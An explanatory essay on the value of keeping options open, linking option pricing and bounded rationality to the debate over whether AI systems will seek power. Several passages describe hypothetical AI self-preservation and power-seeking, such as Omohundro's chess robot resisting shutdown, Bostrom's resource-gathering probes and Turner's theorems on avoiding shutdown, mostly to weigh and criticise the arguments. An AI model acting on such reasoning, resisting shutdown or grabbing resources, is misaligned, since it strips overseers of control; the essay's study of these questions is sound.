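# When keeping options open is worth its cost: power-seeking arguments and limited agents

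## What it means to value an open option

An option is a course of action that an agent can still take later but need not take. A tenant on a monthly lease has the option of moving out, and an oil company with a drilling licence has the option of drilling. An agent is anything that has goals and beliefs and acts in the ways it believes will serve those goals, such as a person, a firm or perhaps an AI system. Economists have long tried to work out how much options are worth, and more recently the question has become part of an argument about artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the starting point for much of the later debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that intelligent agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same means to them, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. Survival and resources are the usual examples of such means, and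 open options are another. If he is right, an advanced AI system might resist being switched off, or try to gain power over people, almost regardless of what its designers built it to do.

The strength of that argument depends partly on how much an option is worth to the agent that holds it, compared with what the agent must give up to keep it. This question isn't specific to computers.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom's example is the tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one in, but people with all sorts of plans have reason to do it, because the trouble from not filing would interfere with most of those plans. The argument about AI concerns options as means, and does not rely on the fact that some people enjoy having choices for their own sake. Power, in the same argument, is the ability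 to bring about a wide range of outcomes, so an agent that gains options will often gain power too.

### Exercising an option, and paying to keep it

To exercise an option is to use it, which usually means giving up the choice of waiting. The economist Robert Pindyck (1990) writes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm that spends money on a factory it cannot unbuild "exercises, or 'kills,' its option to invest". The firm could have waited for news about prices before deciding, but once it has spent the money, it owns the factory whatever the news turns out to be.

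This matters because the spending is irreversible, meaning that the firm cannot undo it, or can do so only at a cost large enough to affect the decision. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can make only steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner would like to sell the plant, but the only likely buyers are other steel companies, and it is now worth less to them too. Trucks and computers are useful in any industry but resell for well below their original price, so even buying ordinary office equipment is partly irreversible.

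The holding cost of an option is everything an agent gives up to keep it open. Sometimes this is a fee, but often there is no direct payment. A firm that waits a year before building a factory, for example, loses a year's income from it and may find that a competitor has entered the market. Time and attention also count. Option value is how much better off the agent expects to be with the option than without it, before subtracting the holding cost. An option is worth keeping when its option value exceeds its holding cost. Much loose talk about "keeping your options open" comes from considering only one of the two.

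"Expects" here refers to an act's expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

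Carrying an umbrella keeps an option open, and the nuisance of carrying it is the holding cost. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes free hands best and getting wet least. But taking the umbrella now gives 4, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Whether an agent will bear an option's holding cost therefore depends on how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, as well as on how it ranks them.

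### A ticket with a refund

Suppose a traveller is buying a plane ticket for a trip that may fall through. The airline sells a non-refundable ticket for $220 and a fully refundable one for $300. If the trip goes ahead, either ticket gets the traveller there. If it falls through, the traveller loses $220 with the non-refundable ticket and nothing with the refundable one.

Call the chance of cancelling p. The non-refundable ticket costs 220 whatever happens. The refundable one costs 300 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 300(1 − p). It is the better buy when

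300(1 − p) < 220, that is, when p > 80/300, or about 27 percent.

Here the option is to return the ticket, and exercising it means claiming the refund and losing the seat. The option value is the expected refund, which is $300 times the probability p of cancelling, and the holding cost is the extra $80. A traveller with a 10 percent chance of cancelling would be paying $80 for an option worth $30, while at 40 percent the option would be worth $120.

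For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every dollar has the same utility. For a traveller short of money, losing the last $80 hurts more than losing the first, and since the refundable ticket risks a larger outlay than the plain one, that traveller's threshold is somewhat above 27 percent. The calculation also assumes that the traveller will find out whether the trip is on in time to claim the refund. The right to a refund would be worthless to someone who found out too late or who already knew when buying the ticket. Most of an option's value comes from the chance to learn something before having to decide.

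Airlines seem to price refunds with this in mind. *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines* (Escobari and Jindapon, 2014) models an airline that sells refundable and non-refundable tickets to people who are unsure whether they will fly. In the model, the gap between the two fares shrinks as travellers' uncertainty resolves, and data from US routes showed strong evidence of the same pattern. Hotels, by contrast, charge roughly 10 to 15 percent of the full price for the right to cancel, with little change as the check-in day approaches, according to *Sticky price for declining risk* (Lacetera, 2024), which used about 25 million room postings from some 3,500 hotels on Booking.com. As with the plane ticket, the break-even chance of cancelling is the extra charge divided by the refundable price, so the premium is worth paying only if the guest thinks there is at least a 10 to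 15 percent chance of not turning up. Someone who books for tomorrow pays about the same premium even though their plans have much less time to change, so the price of an option is a poor guide to what it is worth to a particular buyer.

So far the traveller has been an ideal agent, who knows the refund terms and does the sums without effort. Real agents are bounded, meaning that their information, computation, attention, time or self-control is limited. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s because he wanted a theory of choice suited to the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. An ideal agent would compute the digit before betting, but that would be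 a waste if the computation cost more than the prize.

Refund terms are a small case of the same thing. Suppose that the traveller has to read them to be able to use them (which deadline, which form, cash or voucher) and that the effort is worth $20. The plain ticket needs no reading. The refundable ticket is now the better buy only when

300(1 − p) + 20 < 220, that is, when p > 100/300, or about 33 percent.

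A traveller with a 30 percent chance of cancelling falls between the two thresholds. The refundable ticket would be $10 better for an ideal agent but is $10 worse for this traveller. Neither has made a mistake. Both have the same option and the same chance of using it, but the holding cost is higher for the traveller, who finds reading tiresome.

Some bounded agents do not compare options at all. They take the first one that meets a set standard, which Simon called satisficing. A traveller who accepts any fare under $250 buys the plain ticket without reading the refund terms. The traveller loses nothing by this if the chance of cancelling is below a third, but loses $50 on average if the chance is 50 percent, even after allowing for the effort of reading the terms.

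The example leaves out a difficulty. The traveller has to decide whether to spend the effort before knowing what it will turn up, and that decision takes effort too. Savage suspected that a theory of rational choice could not account for the effort of thinking without running into paradox, though he admitted he could not prove it. Here it is enough to take the $20 as given.

### Useful, chosen, paid for

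People who say that agents "value" open options can mean at least three things, each stronger than the last. They can mean that an option is useful to have when keeping it requires giving up nothing. They can mean that an agent will choose to keep the option in that case. Or they can mean that an agent will give up something else to keep it, up to a limit.

If the airline sold both tickets at $220, the right to a refund could not leave an ideal traveller worse off, since she could ignore it, and any chance of cancelling would make it useful. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proves a general version of this for agents that maximise expected utility. He shows that adding possibilities to the set an agent can choose from never lowers the expected utility of the best one. This result is secure but modest. In *Instrumental Divergence*,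 the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that anything free is harmless to have. This includes birthday candles, and nobody concludes that advanced AI systems will collect those.

Even when both tickets cost $220, a traveller will not necessarily pick the refundable one. A traveller who is certain to fly gains nothing from the refund and has no reason to prefer either ticket. For a traveller who has to read the terms, the effort is equivalent to losing $20, while the expected refund is $220p, where p is the chance of cancelling. If that chance is below about 9 percent, the plain ticket is the better choice. An option is free only if it requires no extra money or attention, and very few options meet that standard. Tarsney grants that most if not all choices involve trade-offs, because each available action closes off some possibilities that another would leave open.

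That leaves payment, and a claim about payment is incomplete without a number. The highest price at which the refundable ticket is still worth buying is 220/(1 − p) for the ideal traveller and 200/(1 − p) for the one who has to read the terms:

| Chance of cancelling | Highest price, terms known | Highest price, terms cost $20 of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $232 | $211 |
| 10% | $244 | $222 |
| 20% | $275 | $250 |
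| 30% | $314 | $286 |
| 50% | $440 | $400 |

In the top row, the bounded traveller would want the refundable ticket to be cheaper than the plain one. Everyone in the table would agree that it is useful to be able to get a refund, but they differ over what it is worth giving up for that option.

Gallow draws the same distinction with wealth. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, he writes, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, since he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take and would probably fail anyway. The same could be true of an AI system and power. Tarsney's results do extend somewhat beyond the free case. If a more powerful position would improve an agent's prospects whatever its goals were, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. How small the risk must be depends on the agent's utilities, as it did for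 the walker with the umbrella.

Arguments that AI systems will seek power need to show that agents would give up a great deal to gain options, not just accept them when they are free. People would resist an attempt to take control away from them, the attempt could fail, and an agent that cared at all about human welfare would be sacrificing something it wanted. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) observes that for the argument to end in catastrophe, it has to show that a wide range of agents would likely pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. It is not enough to prove that extra options never hurt when they are free, or that agents will give up *something* for them, since the traveller who would pay $24 for a refund will not pay $80.

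### Five positions

The five main positions on the value of open options can be compared by how far each supports three claims: that options are useful, that agents choose them when this requires no sacrifice, and that agents will give something up for them, and how much. Bostrom and his followers hold that open options serve almost any final goal, so very different agents can be expected to pursue them. Critics such as Gallow and Thorstad hold that an agent will not necessarily pursue a useful option. Economists of investment treat a firm's right to make, delay, expand or abandon a project as a "real option", whose value sets the most the firm should pay for it. Environmental economists attach a "quasi-option value" to delaying an irreversible act, such as building on untouched land, and measure it by what decision-makers will learn from the delay. Researchers who study bounded agents hold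 that an agent with limited time, attention or self-control often does better with fewer options to choose from later.

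## The view that open options serve almost any goal

Bostrom's thesis builds on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If capable enough, the robot would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more games. It would also try to acquire space, energy and matter, because these would help it play. They would help with almost any other goal too, so Omohundro expected the same behaviour from systems with other goals.

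Omohundro also argued that such systems would come to act as expected utility maximisers. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep travelling in a circle, using up time and energy without becoming better off. Omohundro thought that a system able to rewrite itself would look for weaknesses like this and remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources. Bostrom is more doubtful. He points out that an agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves itself some thinking. Tarsney is also sceptical of such arguments, although he assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs.

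In Bostrom's version of the thesis, some means are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, an inference that Thorstad and Gallow dispute. He lists five such means: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning and information, better technology, and resources. Open options are not on the list, but several of the five help preserve them. For example, an agent must survive to make later choices, and spare resources let it decide later how to use them.

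Bostrom does consider what these things cost. New technology has to be worth the effort of learning to use it, and an agent with reliable advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. But he thinks extra resources would cost almost nothing for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. It could launch one self-copying probe that spread from star to star, so even resources of slight value would be worth collecting. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use the extra resources to keep rechecking its count, as long as it had nothing better to do with them. Agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find the expansion worthwhile. In the terms used for the plane ticket, Bostrom's most alarming predictions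 rely on a very low holding cost at least as much as on a high option value.

### A measure of power

It is hard to argue about a "wide range" of goals without a way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) offered one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. According to Thorstad, most later theorems on the subject build on their model.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting step by step in a world with a fixed set of states. At each step the agent is in one state and chooses an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts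 γ² times as much, and so on. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues specify the states and actions but not the reward function. They then ask what optimal policies have in common across many possible reward functions.

In their main example, the agent begins in a state from which it can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance and two corners, and the agent cannot leave a room after entering it. It can stay indefinitely in either corner of the right room, but in only one corner of the left room. If it steps into the other left corner, it must then step back.

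The right room seems to give the agent more power than the left, and the left more than shutdown. Turner and colleagues define a quantity called POWER to capture this:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions, of [best achievable value from s − reward at s]

The "best achievable value" is the discounted total that an optimal policy would collect starting from state s. It measures how well the agent could do from there if that reward function were its goal, and the average measures how well it could do across many goals. The formula subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already in s and receives that reward whatever it does next. The remaining future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), a total that grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the sum into a weighted average, so that POWER is on the same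 scale as the reward for a single step.

If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the formula gives these results:

| Where the agent is | What it can do | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room, in the corner where it can stay | Stay, or visit the other corner every second step | 0.61 | 0.59 |
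| Right room, in a corner | Stay in either corner | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A random number between 0 and 1 is 1/2 on average, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. In the right room, the agent can always have the better of two corners. In the left room, it can be in one of the corners only half the time, even if that corner is better, and this limit matters more to a patient agent.

The difference between 2/3 and 1/2 is the option value of being in the right room instead of shut down, averaged over these goals. The largest of n such random numbers averages n/(n + 1), so adding a third corner would raise POWER from 0.67 to 0.75, but adding a tenth would raise it only from 0.90 to 0.91. More options are always better here, but an agent that already has nine should not give up much for another.

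### What "most goals" means

The averages in the table depend on which reward functions go into them. If every reward function rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that would hold without assumptions about which goals are likely.

Their solution is to count relabellings, which are all the ways of assigning a reward function's numbers to the states. Suppose an agent must choose one of four states and stay there for ever. One state is shutdown, and the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and another state gets it in the other 18, so shutdown is best one time in four. If the rewards are independent random numbers instead, the chance that shutdown is best is still one in four, since each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. With 999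 other states, it would be one in a thousand.

In their sense, an action is optimal "for most reward functions" if, for every starting reward function, at least as many relabellings favour the action as favour the alternative. "Most" is therefore weaker here than in ordinary use, because it can mean exactly half, although under further conditions the majority is strict for at least some reward functions.

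The count also gives every relabelling the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some relabellings are more likely than others to end up in a real system. They add that it may still be hard to choose a reward function that does not reward dangerous kinds of power-seeking. The count cannot show whether it is, because it includes no information about how people build AI systems.

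### When keeping options open is optimal

Turner and colleagues' result on keeping options open compares two actions available in the same state, such as going right and going left. Its main condition is that the courses open to the agent after going right must include a copy of all those open after going left, once left-hand states have swapped labels with right-hand ones. There are two further conditions:

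- For going right to lead to at least as much POWER, for most reward functions, the agent must be unable to return to the starting state after going left.
- For going right to be optimal at least as often, the agent must have no way from the starting state to the states beyond either action except by taking that action, or one with the same effect.

Given these conditions, which the two rooms satisfy, the result holds at every discount rate. Whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes right strictly better, so left can never be better for more reward functions than right. For some reward functions, right is better both before and after the swap. Suppose the only nonzero rewards are a 1 in the corner of the left room where the agent cannot stay and a 1 in the matching corner of the right room. Once the agent reaches that corner, it collects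 1 at every step on the right but only at every second step on the left. Right is still better after the swap because the two rooms have the same rewards.

Turner and colleagues say the symmetries this requires are hard to satisfy, so they proved another theorem for perfectly patient agents. These agents care only about their average reward in the very long run, which depends only on the state or cycle of states in which they end up. If one set of possible endings contains a relabelled copy of another, and the remaining endings share no states with either set, then for most reward functions it is at least as good to aim for the larger set. Such an agent will therefore tend not to end up in any particular state if it could stay forever in others.

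The theorem implies that an agent will tend to avoid shutdown altogether, because it cannot leave once it is shut down. By contrast, a robot that tends not to stay in the centre of a room forever may still walk across it. In the video game Pac-Man, letting a ghost catch the player leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar point about Atari games, where avoiding death is useful both for finishing the game and for satisfying curiosity.

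Keeping options open can also be harmless or even welcome. Turner and colleagues mention a robot moving through a room with a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

A position with more POWER can also be the optimal choice for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which a very patient agent can move to a position with POWER 3/4 or to one with POWER 2/3. If the rewards are random in the same way as before, moving to the position with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. POWER is an average, so it can be high because a few goals gain a great deal, even though most goals would be better served by going elsewhere.

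The definition assumes that the agent can find the best policy, so it gives strange results for agents that cannot. Anyone could take some sequence of actions that ends in choosing the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone therefore has the power to win. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a world in which the first move leads left or right. On the left, the agent has an astronomically large number of actions, half of which lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An ideal agent can therefore reach three final states on the right but only two on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has two options on the left and one on the right.

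Their remedy is to calculate POWER using the best policy the agent knows. With rewards drawn at random as before, and a perfectly patient agent, the POWER of the starting position is 1/2 if the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three of the final states at will, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. An agent can therefore gain power by learning, without gaining new options. More importantly for bounded agents, an option they cannot find is worth nothing to them, even if it would be valuable to someone else.

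Turner and colleagues proved theorems about optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in. In real tasks the agent often cannot see the full state, and trained systems rarely behave optimally, so Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Larger sets of possibilities

Tarsney's agents make a finite series of choices, interrupted by chance events, and care only about the final outcome, so his approach doesn't require rewards that add up over time. At any point, each plan the agent could follow gives every outcome some probability. Tarsney calls such a list of probabilities a lottery. In his framework, one position confers more power than another when it makes a larger set of lotteries available.

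Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by treating its utilities as random, subject to three assumptions. No outcome is more likely than another to receive a given utility. No pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. When two choices are equally good, the agent picks at random. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems would be anything like random.

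He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. If a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, power is weakly convergent. If it is more likely to do so, power is strictly convergent, and if it does so with probability 1, power is absolutely convergent. The strength depends on what makes one set "larger" than another:

| Relation | What the larger set contains | How strongly convergent |
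|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The whole smaller set and something more | Strictly |
| Interiority | The whole smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | Absolutely |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the smaller set and something more | Weakly |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | Strictly |

An agent may choose the smaller of two sets of options even when the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. For example, one position might let the agent choose outcome A or B, while another lets it choose A, B or C. An agent that likes C best will take the second position. One that likes A or B best has no reason to prefer either position and picks at random. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite (ignoring ties), the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3)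 = 2/3.

With interiority, every agent gains from having the larger set of options. Suppose the smaller set contains only an equal chance of A, B and C, while the larger one contains every lottery that gives each of them at least a 20 percent chance. The agent can then raise the probability of its favourite outcome, whichever that is, from a third to 60 percent. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power have roughly this effect, since they can help an agent pursue whatever goals it has. He concedes that this requires a good deal of idealisation.

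Inclusion and interiority rarely apply to real choices, which nearly always involve trade-offs, so Tarsney also allows relabelling. But relabelling has a drawback, as his example of permuted inclusion shows. An agent that goes up gets outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. An agent that goes down can choose between two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other moves still more probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Going down therefore offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery plus an extra option. But the extra option appeals only to agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is still equally likely to go up or down.

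Permuted interiority avoids this problem because the extra room leads some agents to choose the larger set when they would otherwise have chosen the smaller one. Not every agent does so, since an agent may dislike every outcome that the larger set lets it influence.

Survival fits the framework fairly well. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has others. Survival is therefore better by inclusion, and usually by interiority.

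These results also bear on what an agent would pay. Suppose that it can accept a safe position with few options, or take a risk p of a bad outcome in order to reach a position with more. Write L for the expected utility of the larger set of options, S for that of the smaller set, and B for the utility of the bad outcome, which is worse than either. The agent should take the risk when

(1 − p)L + pB > S, that is, when p < (L − S)/(L − B).

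The numerator, L minus S, is the option value. If L is 0.7, S is 0.6 and B is 0, the agent should accept any risk below about 14 percent. If L is 0.95, S is 0.94 and B is still 0, it should accept no more than about 1 percent, although the set of lotteries may have grown just as much. Interiority guarantees that L is greater than S, so some risk is always acceptable. Inclusion guarantees only that L is at least as large as S, and if they are equal, the agent should take no risk. An agent already satisfied with its prospects will risk little for more power, and Tarsney's theorems set no minimum on how much it will risk.

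### Free information

Bostrom's list of convergent means included information, and the case for it is much older than the debate about AI. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson, and to a proof that Savage published in 1954.

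Hosiasson wrote about a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which will come out only if the weather is fine. Suppose the chance of fine weather is 60 percent, the trip is worth 10 if it is fine and −5 if it rains, and staying at home is worth 0. Without a forecast, the photographer should go, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. With a perfect forecast, the photographer would go only in fine weather, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the forecast is worth 2. If a trip in the rain were worth 1 instead of −5, the photographer would go regardless and the forecast would be worth nothing.

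Good's proof generalises this. Let P(k) be the probability that the observation has result k, and EU(j | k) the expected utility of act j given that result. Then

Σₖ P(k) × maxⱼ EU(j | k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(k) × EU(j | k)

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it has to pick one act for all of them. The agent on the left could choose that same act after every result, so the left side cannot be smaller. It is larger unless some single act would be best whatever the agent observed. Tarsney treats the theorem as a case of inclusion, since an agent that gains information can ignore it, so it can still choose any lottery it could choose before.

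As with the refund terms, effort can outweigh the benefit: if reading the forecast took effort worth 3, the photographer should leave it unread. Information can also be worth avoiding when getting it takes no effort. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first look at a summary of the novel's plot. The summary would reveal the villain and spoil the better book, so the reader rationally prefers not to see it. The usual proof assumes that learning something does not change the value of the acts themselves. It also assumes that the agent will reason and choose well afterwards, which an agent with limited self-control may not do.

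Bostrom adds another condition, that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. If they can, the agent may gain by limiting itself. Omohundro gives the example of an agent in a conflict that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and lets its opponent see the change. The agent has given up the option of backing down and will now retaliate even when doing so harms it. This makes it safer, because the opponent has reason not to attack.

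### Why power gives no complete ranking

Tarsney's four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. He proves that no complete ranking can ensure that a random agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. This includes rankings based on a single measure, such as the average of the highest probabilities that an agent could give to each possible event.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control over three possible outcomes. The first lets the agent eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving a 50 percent chance of each of the other two. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 60 percent, leaving a 20 percent chance of each of the others.

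An easily pleased agent gives utility 1 to two of the outcomes and 0 to the third. In the first position it can eliminate the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1. In the second it can get at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses the first. A hard-to-please agent gives utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two. It chooses the second position, because raising the probability of its favourite gives it an expected utility of 3/5, while eliminating a bad outcome gives it only 1/2.

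Both positions treat the three outcomes alike, so relabelling the outcomes cannot settle which position ranks higher. A random agent will almost certainly choose the first position if nearly all agents are easily pleased, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's three assumptions allow either population. A complete ranking would therefore be wrong about one population if it put either position above the other, and wrong about both if it ranked them equally.

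A more specific assumption about goals produces a prediction. Let the worst outcome have utility 0, the best 1, and the middle one m. The first position gives (1 + m)/2 and the second gives 3/5 + m/5, so the first is better whenever m is greater than 1/3. If the three utilities start as independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and are then rescaled to this form, m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two-thirds of agents would then choose the first position, which eliminates an outcome, and one-third would choose the second, which promotes their favourite. Tarsney expects convergence to be more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but predicting choices like this one requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

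## The view that a useful option need not be pursued

Most philosophers who doubt instrumental convergence accept that some positions are more useful to an agent than others. They object to Bostrom's inference that agents will probably pursue those positions. Gallow's remark about becoming a billionaire also applies to technology and other resources.

Suppose an agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Advanced technology might be useful to the agent, but developing it would delay the milk. Gallow thinks people miss the difference between being useful and being worth pursuing because the word "incentivised" is ambiguous. The claim that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain power may mean that power would help it, which is fairly easy to show, or that seeking power would be its best course of action, which is harder to show.

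A common reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire such things at so little cost that it would hardly notice. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems half right. How long an attempt takes and how likely it is to fail depend largely on the agent's abilities, but how much the agent minds the delay, or the damage it does along the way, depends on what it wants. Bostrom's self-copying probe would have a low cost for a patient agent that didn't care what the probe consumed, but not for an agent that did care, however intelligent it was.

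### Desires drawn at random

Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit directly. He represents an agent's desires by a function that assigns each way the world might turn out (a "world") a number for how well it satisfies the agent. Since nobody knows which function a future agent will have, he draws one at random, subject to three conditions. The expected number is the same for every world. Each world's number is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. And how much the agent likes some worlds is independent of how much it likes others. In a choice among n acts, Gallow defines a bias towards an act as a probability above 1/n that the agent chooses it.

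Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. But with three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose an agent chooses between one act with a certain outcome and two that amount to coin tosses, all leading to different worlds, and the worlds' values all come from the same bell curve. The certain act's value is a single draw, while a coin toss's value is the average of two draws and so tends to be nearer the middle. The certain act is therefore more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. The agent takes it about 37 percent of the time and each coin toss about 32 percent.

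This is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think it favours the means on Bostrom's list. If anything, an agent that makes itself more intelligent leaves more to chance, because it can't yet tell what it will choose afterwards.

Gallow's worlds are detailed enough to include which act the agent performed, so the agent may care about how it gets something as well as what it gets. Suppose that for every outcome there is an act sure to bring it about, and that there is also one act with an uncertain result. If the agent cares only about outcomes, the uncertain act can never be better than all the others. If it may also care about the acts themselves, it might prefer the uncertain one because it enjoys not knowing. Gallow defends the detailed description on the ground that agents in the real world can have preferences about anything. A supporter of Bostrom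 could answer that an agent built to make paperclips is unlikely to have strong preferences about every possible way to make one. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what the agent wants, and Bostrom's thesis was meant to hold for almost any goal.

### Take or wait

Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open. In his example, an agent is offered a series of prizes, one a day. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If the agent's desires for the n prizes are independent and come from the same distribution, each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent therefore takes the first prize with probability 1/n, so with ten prizes it waits on the first day 90 percent of the time.

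The bias does not depend on how the agent plans. An agent that commits to a complete plan at the start has only one plan that begins by taking the first prize. An agent that decides afresh each day, while predicting its own later choices, compares the first prize with the best of the rest. The exact probability depends on the distribution. If agents of this kind were nearly always lukewarm about the first prize but felt strongly for or against the others, they would take it less often, though Gallow proves that the probability can't fall below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or one in 512 for ten prizes.

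Waiting is free in this game. Suppose instead that an agent that turns down the first prize must pay a single charge, that it knows how much it would like each prize, and that these utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The chance that it waits is then:

| Number of prizes | No charge | Charge of 0.2 | Charge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 13% |
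| 10 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 79% | 49% |

No prize is worth more than 1, so the half of agents that value the first prize above 0.5 will never give up 0.5 to see the others, however many there are. When waiting means giving up 0.5, going from two prizes to ten makes waiting about three times as likely, but going from ten to 100 raises the probability by only nine percentage points.

Take or wait also illustrates an objection that a reader raised in the comments on *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, an earlier version of Gallow's paper. Gallow had proved that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans. The reader pointed out that nearly all of the best plans could still share a first step, such as improving the agent's technology. In the game, any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but nine out of ten plans begin by waiting. Gallow replied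 that there are two opposing biases in such cases. More plans may begin with a step that gains power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger.

The reader then proposed a case in which neither bias applies, because the technology makes the agent's later acts more powerful without adding to their number. Whether a random agent would want the technology depends on whether its desires for different worlds are independent. Suppose the agent can move the world to point 1, 2 or 3 on some scale without the technology, and to point 10, 20 or 30 with it. If it values all six points independently, its favourite is equally likely to be in either group. But suppose it values points 1, 2 and 3 alike because they are so close together, while 10, 20 and 30 are far enough apart for it to value them independently. It then has one real option without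 the technology and three with it, so it prefers the technology three times in four. Another reader thought that real agents would value similar worlds similarly. If so, Gallow's model leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting more control over the world.

### Russian roulette

An agent can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards staying alive. Gallow's clearest example is a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option and many begin with playing, so a random agent that fixes its plan in advance will probably play. A random agent that decides round by round will probably play too, though it is somewhat more likely to choose safety than one that plans in advance.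 An agent that most wants to stop after exactly three rounds has a 58 percent chance of surviving them.

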